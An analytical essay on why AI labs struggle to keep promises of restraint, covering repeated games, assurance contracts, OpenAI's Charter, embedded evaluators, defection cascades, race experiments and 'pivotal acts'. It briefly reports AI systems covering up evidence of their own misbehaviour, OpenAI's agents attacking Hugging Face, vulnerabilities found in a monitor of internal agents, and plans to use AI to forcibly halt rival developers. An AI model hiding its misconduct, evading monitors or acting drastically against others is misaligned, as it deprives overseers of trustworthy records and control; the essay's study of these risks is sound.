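In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. The result depends on an audience that punishes broken promises. A lab's audience includes its customers, investors and staff, and Amodei offers some evidence that staff matter. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. Amodei is an interested party, and his account is about rewards for good practice. It doesn't show that anyone punishes a lab for breaking its word. Whether anyone does depends on what happened to earlier promises.

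### Repeated play and the chance of being caught

The threat of retaliation in later rounds deters a lab from cheating only if its rivals are likely to find out.

Suppose two labs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each holds back until it catches the other defecting, and then never holds back again. Let *q* be the chance that a lab detects its rival's defection in the round when it happens. Let δ (delta) be the weight a lab gives to the next round compared with this one. If a lab cares equally about every round but the race may end at any time, δ is the probability that there will be another round.

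A lab that always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Suppose it defects once and then goes back to holding back. It gets T now. If its rival has noticed, which has probability *q*, it gets P in every later round, and otherwise it gets R as before. Defecting is therefore worth

T + δ[*q*P + (1 − *q*)R] / (1 − δ)

Comparing the two totals shows that restraint holds when

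*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

A lab gains T − R by cheating once and loses R − P in each later round if its rival catches it. With T=5, R=3 and P=1, both amounts are 2, so the condition becomes *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

| δ | Further rounds expected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | No chance is high enough |

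With these payoffs, the chance of detection needed to keep a lab to its promise is one divided by the number of further rounds the lab expects. A lab that expects nine more rounds will keep its promise even if its rivals would catch only one breach in nine, but a lab that expects one and a half will keep it only if they would catch at least two in three. So a promise needs little checking early in a race, but a lot once the labs believe the race is nearly over.

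In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors. If other labs' leaders agree with him, occasional leaks to the press are unlikely to make labs keep their promises of restraint.

The formula probably understates the checking needed, because a breach late in the race might win it. If T is 9 instead of 5, the required *q* at δ=0.9 rises from 0.11 to 0.33, and at δ=0.6 no amount of checking is enough. Rivals may also be reluctant to end cooperation for good over one breach. If they retaliate for only three rounds, *q* has to be at least 0.41 at δ=0.9, even with T at 5.

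Permanent retaliation can end cooperation over a false accusation. If the chance of a false accusation is 2 per cent in each round, and one is enough to end cooperation, it is more likely than not to have ended by round 35. Checking therefore has to clear innocent labs as well as catch guilty ones.

### Promises that bind only together

Even perfect checking doesn't help a lab that holds back first if its rivals then don't. A conditional commitment avoids this by making each lab's restraint depend on the others'. An assurance contract, for example, binds nobody until every named party has signed. Some crowdfunding sites similarly take no money from backers unless a project reaches its target.

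Suppose two labs in the assurance game can sign an enforceable contract to hold back. If both sign, each gets 4. If either refuses, the contract is void and at worst they race, for 2 each. Signing therefore gets a lab either 4 or 2, while refusing gets it 2. The lab loses nothing by signing, however little it trusts its rival, whereas without the contract it needed to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back.

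An assurance contract is even more useful with several rivals. A lab that was 90 per cent sure that each of four rivals would hold back was not quite confident enough to risk holding back itself. It could safely sign the contract, though, because it would start holding back only when the other four had signed.

Signing a contract doesn't remove the temptation to cheat afterwards. In a prisoner's dilemma, the contract still needs a penalty for cheating, or enough checking over enough rounds.

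Requiring every signature also gives each named party a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, can come into force only after 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A single company that doesn't believe in the danger could block a contract among labs in the same way.

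A lower threshold, such as four labs out of five, would remove the veto but leave the fifth lab free to race. The other four might accept this if the fifth were far behind. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying those who sign if too few others join them. Signing would then be strictly better than refusing, even for someone who expected the contract to fail. A government could pay enough to matter to a frontier lab, but it is hard to see who else would.

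In Amodei's plan of September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but limits on the pace of progress would wait for agreement among companies and, eventually, governments. The Indian Express reported his view that American companies should not slow down unilaterally if Chinese labs are free to keep advancing. Treating the two commitments differently makes sense because a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead, a greater loss than the secrecy and staff time it gives up by admitting evaluators alone. The wider plans for pacing also raise competition law issues, which a later section covers.

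### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made an unusually bold promise of restraint in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. Its stated reason was concern that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

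If rivals believed OpenAI's promise to stand aside and help, it could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 1 and all capabilities known, a leader whose capability was only 0.1 above OpenAI's would run a 90 per cent risk of disaster to stay in front. If OpenAI stood aside and the next rival were 0.5 behind, the risk would fall to 50 per cent, before counting any help from OpenAI.

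The trigger is vague, though. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. Somebody would have to estimate that chance, and informed people disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. They might also disagree about whether a given system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. And the promise applies only if another project gets close before OpenAI does, so it requires nothing of OpenAI as long as OpenAI thinks it is ahead.

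The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close to AGI. If OpenAI decides that the rival falls short on any of these, it can keep competing. The rival could try to change OpenAI's mind with evidence, but it would have to show its progress to a competitor that had not yet agreed to stop. It is also unclear what stopping would involve. OpenAI might halt its training runs, or it might only delay a release.

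A promise is easier to enforce when it is part of a contract with a named partner. OpenAI had such a contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI were achieved. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and could afford lawyers, so OpenAI couldn't reinterpret the clause as it liked. But the clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026, according to Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who traced its wording over the years. Partners can agree to drop a contract, and other people who were relying on it may have no say.

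It is unclear whether the Charter's promise still stands. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, listed the promise and the rest of the Charter as having survived the restructuring. OpenAI then published new principles in April 2026, which Euronews (2026) took to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August and still included the promise. A rival would be unwise to rely on it, because OpenAI could cite the newer principles if it wanted to keep competing and the Charter if it wanted credit for caution.

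### What embedded evaluators can check

A lab's employees are the people best placed to tell whether it is keeping a promise. As a first step, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of third-party evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, with desks, badges, laptops and most of the permissions that its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

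Outside evaluators had mostly tested models before release. Those tests can't reveal a secret training run or a dangerous model that a lab uses only internally. Someone inside the company is more likely to notice either.

Evaluators are probably better at checking what a lab did than at checking whether a model is safe. If a lab promises to run a certain test before using a model internally, the test should leave records, and evaluators can read them and question the staff. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether the results of safety tests apply outside the settings tested. That difficulty matters more for a promise not to release a model until it is safe than for a promise not to start a training run.

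Outsiders have found problems even on short visits. METR's *Updates* include a three-week exercise, published in October 2026, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier that year, a METR employee did a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found new vulnerabilities.

Outside investigations of AI developers are limited by time and staff. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgement than human researchers. In Global Security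 Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticized the size of METR's team at Anthropic. He said six people can't audit a frontier lab, and pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

A lab that tried to deceive its evaluators would be even harder to catch. Evaluators with employee-like access could still miss a secret project that managers hid from most employees. Records may also become less reliable. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so evaluators can't assume that a log is complete even if the staff are honest.

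### Who can publish the findings

Rival labs learn about a breach only if the evaluators can tell them. Suppose evaluators notice 80 per cent of breaches but the lab can suppress half of their reports. Rivals then have a 40 per cent chance of hearing about a breach. In the repeated game above, that is more than enough to deter a breach at δ=0.9 but too little at δ=0.6.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September that evaluators would have editorial independence. But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

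The labs worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. This worry is reasonable, since an evaluator may need the very information a lab considers secret to explain a risk. One proposal was to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but sacrifice some trust between labs, because a team that had seen inside two labs could judge both by the same standard.

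Anthropic's agreement with METR addresses the publication problem fairly well. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover, so a rival would at least learn that Anthropic was hiding something. METR's team still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

### Who appoints and pays the evaluators

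Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A lab can therefore avoid a critic it dislikes, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

METR runs on donations, though AI companies have given it free usage and access to their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably withstand losing any one lab's goodwill, though perhaps not its access. Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, and pays Accenture directly for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, and Accenture seems to fail that test.

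A similar doubt applies to Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators, which studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

### What was in place by December 2026

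OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table sets them beside Anthropic's, using details from Reuters, thezvi and Mother Jones.

| Lab and evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
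| Anthropic: Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and alignment | Early stage, with less access than METR |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
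| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Only METR's team at Anthropic had access close to an employee's. OpenAI's evaluators had no access to its internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who was not on the approved list contacted Apollo's team, the team had to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

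These rules could discourage employees who know about a breach from reporting it. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside evaluators, and thezvi reports that the ostensible reason was improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

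OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI also presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is a voluntary agreement from September 2026 in which six companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI's programme may well meet that commitment, but Altman had promised more than the Accord asks for.

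For rival labs, the scope of the work is a bigger problem than its length. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments may reveal a great deal about OpenAI's models, and Apollo's work on whether models deceive their developers could be useful to every lab. But a rival would learn little from them about whether OpenAI was keeping an agreed pause.

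Both companies' arrangements are also voluntary. In Schelling's terms, neither lab has given up the option of ending the evaluators' access after an awkward report, though doing so would attract attention. In November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. If such a law let a regulator appoint the evaluators, it could also address the problem of labs choosing their own.

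## How does the expectation of defection spread?

A lab can rarely observe its rivals directly, so it decides whether to keep a shared restraint partly based on what it has heard about them. One breach, or a rumour of one, can lead all the other labs to expect defection. If some of them then break the restraint, they fulfil that expectation. The result may be a defection norm, a shared expectation in a community that members will break restraints or that doing so is acceptable.

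### The two beliefs behind a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), that people follow a social norm because they hold two beliefs. They believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others think they ought to follow it too and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation).

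Suppose labs have a norm of testing new models for dangerous abilities before release. A research director is happy to run the tests as long as she believes that other labs run them (her empirical expectation) and would think badly of hers for skipping them (her normative expectation). Then she hears that two rivals have stopped testing, which weakens her empirical expectation. If nobody criticises those rivals, her normative expectation weakens too. She may now skip the tests, although she thinks the models are just as dangerous as before.

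Bicchieri argues that a norm can turn a game like the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, because people who accept the norm prefer to cooperate as long as they expect others to. Labs with a strong norm of testing might therefore keep testing even without fines. But if they stop expecting others to cooperate, they return to the original game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, Schelling described norms in 1966 as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations, which lead people to behave in ways that reinforce them. A norm of defection reinforces itself in the same way as a norm of restraint.

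The two expectations can also conflict, as when all labs praise testing but few do it. Bicchieri and Xiao (2008) studied such conflicts with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another player who has no say. The researchers led the dictators to expect either selfishness or fairness from others. When the two expectations conflicted, what dictators thought others would do predicted their choices, while what they thought others approved of made no significant difference. If labs behave similarly, they will give more weight to evidence of what a rival does than to its statement of principles. A campaigner who complains that every lab is cutting corners may then encourage labs to cut more.

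### A chain of ten defections

People differ in how many others they need to see break a norm before they break it themselves. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number a person's threshold. His main example was a riot, where joining becomes safer as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to apply to any yes-or-no decision that depends on how many others have made the same choice.

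Suppose ten developers have agreed to pause training. Developer A will break the pause whatever the others do, so its threshold is 0. Developer B will break it once one other developer has, C once two others have, and so on up to J, which waits for nine.

| Developer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
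| With B more patient | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With the original thresholds, A defects, which is enough to make B defect. C has now seen two defections, so it defects too, and the chain continues until all ten have broken the pause.

If B waits for two defections instead of one, A still defects, but no developer has a threshold of 1. B and C both wait for a second defection that never comes, so nine of the ten developers keep the pause. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

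A journalist would probably describe the first case as a reckless industry and the second as a responsible industry with one rogue developer, though nine of the ten developers are identical in both. Granovetter therefore warns against inferring people's attitudes from what their group ends up doing. If a real pause collapsed, that would be weak evidence that most labs had never wanted it.

Patience is worth most in the developers that are quickest to follow. If F waited for one more defection instead of B, the chain would stop after five. If J would never defect, the chain would stop only after nine. So a government that could strengthen only one developer's commitment should choose B, not the most cautious company or even one in the middle. (It could also work on A, but A may be beyond persuasion.)

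Even with a more patient B, the pause isn't safe. If any of the nine breaks it by accident, or the others wrongly believe that it has, the count reaches two and everyone else follows. If each of the nine has a 5 per cent chance of such an error, the chance of at least one is 37 per cent. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups, and therefore more predictable. Here, randomness would make the two groups more alike because an error would eventually end the pause in the patient group too.

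In this simple version of the model, no one can change course after defecting, whereas real labs could investigate a false report and return to the pause. The model also counts every defection equally, but labs would probably react far more strongly to a breach by the leader than to one by a small company.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

People in AI often justify going ahead by saying that someone else would build the system anyway. Even supporters of a slowdown accept a milder version of this argument. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed a 2026 letter acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

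The claim is true if at least one rival would build the system regardless of what the lab did. If each of ten rivals has an independent 20 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one will is 89 per cent.

Even if a rival would eventually build a dangerous system, that doesn't by itself justify a lab building it first. If the nearest rival is a year behind, a lab that holds back may delay the danger by a year, giving others time for safety research. Building the system may also help rivals catch up by showing that it is possible and attracting investors. The justification also depends on whether it matters who builds the system first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing about states, point out that losing a race to AGI is much less frightening if AGI would not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

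The claim can also be self-fulfilling. In the assurance game used earlier, if two labs each think the other is 50 per cent likely to hold back, both will build the system, and each can say afterwards that it was right to doubt the other. If each had instead put the likelihood at 80 per cent, above the two-thirds needed for holding back to be worthwhile, both would have held back and their trust would have proved equally justified.

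In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival would build the system even if it knew that nobody else would, so the claim that it will build is true whatever anyone believes. In an assurance game, the rival builds only because it expects others to, and a credible promise could change its mind. A lab can't tell which situation it is in from the rival's conduct alone, because a rival racing out of fear looks the same as one racing out of ambition.

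Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there is no urgent need to race if other countries, such as China, aren't planning to build AGI quickly. So a country's case for racing depends heavily on what it thinks the others are planning, and a mistake could do great harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

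The example of the ten developers shows another weakness in the claim. The claim is true for B to J in both versions, because A always defects. But when B is more patient, B to J all still hold back, since one defector isn't enough to make defecting worthwhile for them. A lab therefore needs to know how many others will defect, and how far ahead they would get, before the claim gives it a reason to join them.

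### Private support mistaken for opposition

People can also be wrong about what their colleagues want. Social psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" when people all behave the same way in public but wrongly believe that their private views differ from everyone else's. Bicchieri gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but take other women's veils as a sign of religious conviction, so each thinks she is the exception and says nothing.

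She also cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

Something similar could easily happen inside a lab. A researcher who would welcome a pause still comes to work and helps train the next model. Her colleagues see this and conclude that she favours going faster, and she concludes the same about them. If people with doubts also keep quiet for fear of looking disloyal, the office may seem unanimous when it is not.

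*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their own views on AI safety. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent agreed that safety work slows down progress. But 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers were much more worried than academics and engineers.

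These answers concern risk, and someone can worry about catastrophe without wanting a pause. To test for pluralistic ignorance, a survey would have to ask researchers whether they support a pause and how they think their colleagues answered. No such survey seems to exist, so the claim that AI researchers underestimate one another's support for restraint is plausible but unproven.

If they do underestimate it, a public statement can help. Suppose ten researchers all favour a pause, but each will say so only alongside at least three others. All ten stay silent because none of them will go first. A letter can work like an assurance contract. If the organiser keeps the signatures confidential until there are at least four, all ten can safely sign, and the published letter then reveals the views they already held.

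Publishing the names also does more than a confidential poll would. A poll might tell each researcher that most of her colleagues agree with her, but she may not know whether they have seen the result. Once the letter is in the newspapers, she knows that her colleagues are aware of the agreement too, and she can raise the subject at work without explaining that she isn't alone.

Restraint can also break down when defection becomes public. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others because nobody sees how many people ignore them, but may decay very quickly once people find out. If it came out that most labs were secretly skipping a safety test, the few that still ran it might stop.

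A letter from employees mainly changes normative expectations, because it shows what people at the labs think ought to happen. It is weaker evidence of what the labs will do, and most signers do not decide when to train or release a model.

### Experiments on cooperation

Economists often study conditional cooperation with a public-goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 to each of the four players, so it returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything, and 20 if nobody gives anything.

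Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001, *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*) asked 44 students how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Half gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave.

Many of the conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the others' average, which is enough to make cooperation break down. If everyone starts by giving 20 and then gives 90 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to about 7 after ten rounds, even though nobody in this example wants cooperation to end.

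Punishment can stop the decline. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter had 240 students play a similar game in groups that changed every round. In some rounds, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else in the group. About three quarters of the students gave 5 or less out of 20 in the last round without punishment, while about three quarters gave 15 or more in the last round with it. Students paid to punish even though they would never meet the same people again.

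A lab could punish a rival in similar ways, for example by publicly criticising it or refusing to share safety research. But the students could see exactly what everyone had given, whereas labs would first need some way to find out who had cheated.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the nearest thing to a public experiment on an AI race. It analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, safe development moved a player one step forward and unsafe development one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, and the player in front at the end won a prize. Unsafe choices raised a winner's risk of losing everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

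The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players who disliked risk would be more careful than others. They found no significant evidence for either prediction. Players often chose unsafe development even at 90 per cent.

The best predictor of an unsafe move was the opponent's previous move. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds of that player switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. This would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

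The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the player further ahead was less likely to turn unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis included the player's first move. For players who had just been unsafe themselves, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The researchers also warn that the figures don't show that one move caused the next.

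### Simulated races

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated how safe and unsafe conduct spread through a population of 100 developers. The developers race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever is doing better. Some always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, and one who is always unsafe loses everything with probability *d*. Two developers who make the same choice share the prize, but two unsafe ones finish sooner and so earn 1.5 times as much per round if nothing goes wrong. Safety is therefore better for the pair when 1.5(1 − *d*) is less than 1, or when *d* is above 33 per cent.

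Even so, safety may not spread. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, for a total of 1.5, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. Safety spreads only when 0.5 is more than 1.5 × 1.5 × (1 − *d*), which requires *d* to be above 78 per cent.

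| Risk of losing everything (*d*) | Better for developers as a group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Copying a rival's behavior doesn't help in a short race. A developer that starts safe against an unsafe rival loses half a step in the first round. It then copies the rival and moves at the same speed, so it never catches up. In a long race, where the earnings along the way matter more, the copiers and the always-safe developers do much better. This is another reason restraint is harder when labs believe AGI is near.

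Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle row of the table and could do harm in the top row. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to everyone else. If an accident could hurt the public, safety might be better for society even if the risk of one were well below 33 per cent.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adapted the model to study penalties and rewards. In its version, developers also share a market in each round in proportion to their speed, and safe developers pay a cost. If the market is worth 4, the cost is 1 and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, an unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 2.4 per round, while the safe one gets 0.6 after paying the cost. The 2026 experiment used the same payoffs, so it partly tested the model on people.

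People responded to their opponents, as the copiers in the model do, so the 2026 researchers added a copier that starts with an unsafe move. In this model, two copiers that start with the same move, safe or unsafe, repeat it until the race ends. If one starts safe and the other unsafe, they swap moves every round.

Another follow-up, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that punishing all unsafe conduct can also suppress beneficial innovation when the risk is low. Punishing only developers who had voluntarily committed to safety greatly reduced unsafe conduct without suppressing that innovation. A real lab could try to avoid punishment by promising nothing, but rivals would then have good reason to expect unsafe conduct from it.

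These simulations can show what would happen if developers copied successful rivals, but they are not evidence that developers do this, because the researchers built that rule into the model.

### Role-played races

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams, usually of two or three people, play the United States, China and large technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, which they can keep secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on the experience of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

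Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. In those that did, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources would not. In one example from the paper, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly continues advancing it.

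No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This was true even though many players knew the subject well. In at least ten games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and four games were for AI companies.

But the game may encourage defection. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and a team that breaks its word near the end suffers little for it, because nobody has to deal with it the next day. Asking players in secret whether to cheat also reminds them that they can. The paper relies on the recollections of the facilitators, who had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also helped design the game and decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions.

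The best outcomes followed agreements with rigorous verification and years of trust-building within the game. The facilitators considered how much verification there was when judging how easy it was to defect, so this result partly reflects what they already believed.

### How companies differ from players

Most participants in these experiments were strangers who could not talk to one another, sign contracts or hire inspectors. Labs can do all three, within the limits of competition law, which should make restraint easier for them than for the participants.

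Other differences between labs and the students in the experiments make cooperation harder for labs. A student who cooperates alone loses a little money, while a lab could lose billions and its place at the frontier. Anger at cheats seems to have been an important reason why students paid to punish them, and a company's board may be less willing to spend money for that reason. A lab's chief executive also has to persuade investors, who may not share the executive's fear of a catastrophe.

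The greatest difficulty is that there are so few frontier labs. An experiment with hundreds of people gives a fairly reliable average, but we can infer little from it about five particular companies. If labs were like the students in the public-goods game, each would have about a 30 per cent chance of being one that never cooperates, and a group of five would have only a 17 per cent chance of containing no such lab.

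Labs have dealt with one another for years, and a rival's past conduct is much better evidence of what it will do than the behaviour of students playing a game with strangers.

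## What does it cost to plan drastic action alone?

Labs also judge a rival by what they think it would do if it won. Some AI safety researchers believe the first group to build a powerful AI it can control should use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Critics think such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out, because other developers hear about it and have less reason to hold back.

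### What a pivotal act is

A pivotal act is a drastic action that one group takes, using advanced AI, to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI escaping human control. His definition is broader and covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The blog post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes this definition and suggests that most people picked up the term from context and never read the article that defines it.

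Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act strictly so that people can't stretch the term to cover every useful piece of safety work. He compares AI development to dealing from a pack of cards in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. Raising the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

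This definition doesn't require force. One of its examples is using AI to run fifty simulated researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they have time to solve the safety problem. An effective international ban might also count. The argument about trust concerns a narrower plan, in which one group forcibly shuts down the others.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, starts from the view that a sufficiently powerful AI, built with the techniques we have, would almost certainly kill everyone. His argument for a pivotal act then goes roughly like this:

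1. The chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so no lead lasts long. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
2. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the danger, because weaker groups would eventually catch up. Removing it would take a complete halt to progress in both chips and software, everywhere.
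3. A developer that builds a weak, safe AI and stops there does nothing about the others.
4. So while only one or a few developers have a powerful AI, one of them must use it to do something big enough to stop the rest.

His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. He says he doesn't advocate this and that it slightly overstates how powerful the AI would have to be. He chose it because every pivotal act he knows of is outside what people will discuss politely. He is candid about this, but listeners still have to guess what he would want a lab to do.

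Yudkowsky also admits that the act itself would be dangerous. In his view, no AI is both weak enough to be safe by default and strong enough to stop everyone else. He would still accept an AI that could stop them if the chance of its killing more than a billion people were below 50 per cent. That risk is reasonable if the alternative is near-certain extinction, but appalling to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent. A rival lab might well want to know which of its competitors' leaders would accept it.

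The second step is probably the weakest. Governments might be able to control advanced chips for decades, or the weaker groups might take much longer to catch up than he expects. Holding back together would then gain enough time to be very valuable, and nobody would need to act alone.

### The harm an intention can do

Earlier in 2022, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had argued that an organisation does harm merely by intending to shut down all other AI projects by force. It would have to hire people who could accept or at least tolerate a very hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Such people would find it hard to work with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions would stop wanting to work with them.

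Critch expected distrust inside the organisation too. As a team grows, its members no longer all know one another, some leave for other employers, and new recruits question the founders' beliefs. Most companies can tolerate this, but in a team with a plan like this one, a colleague who has doubts looks like someone who might betray the team. If the team did get a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the AI down or prepare a defence.

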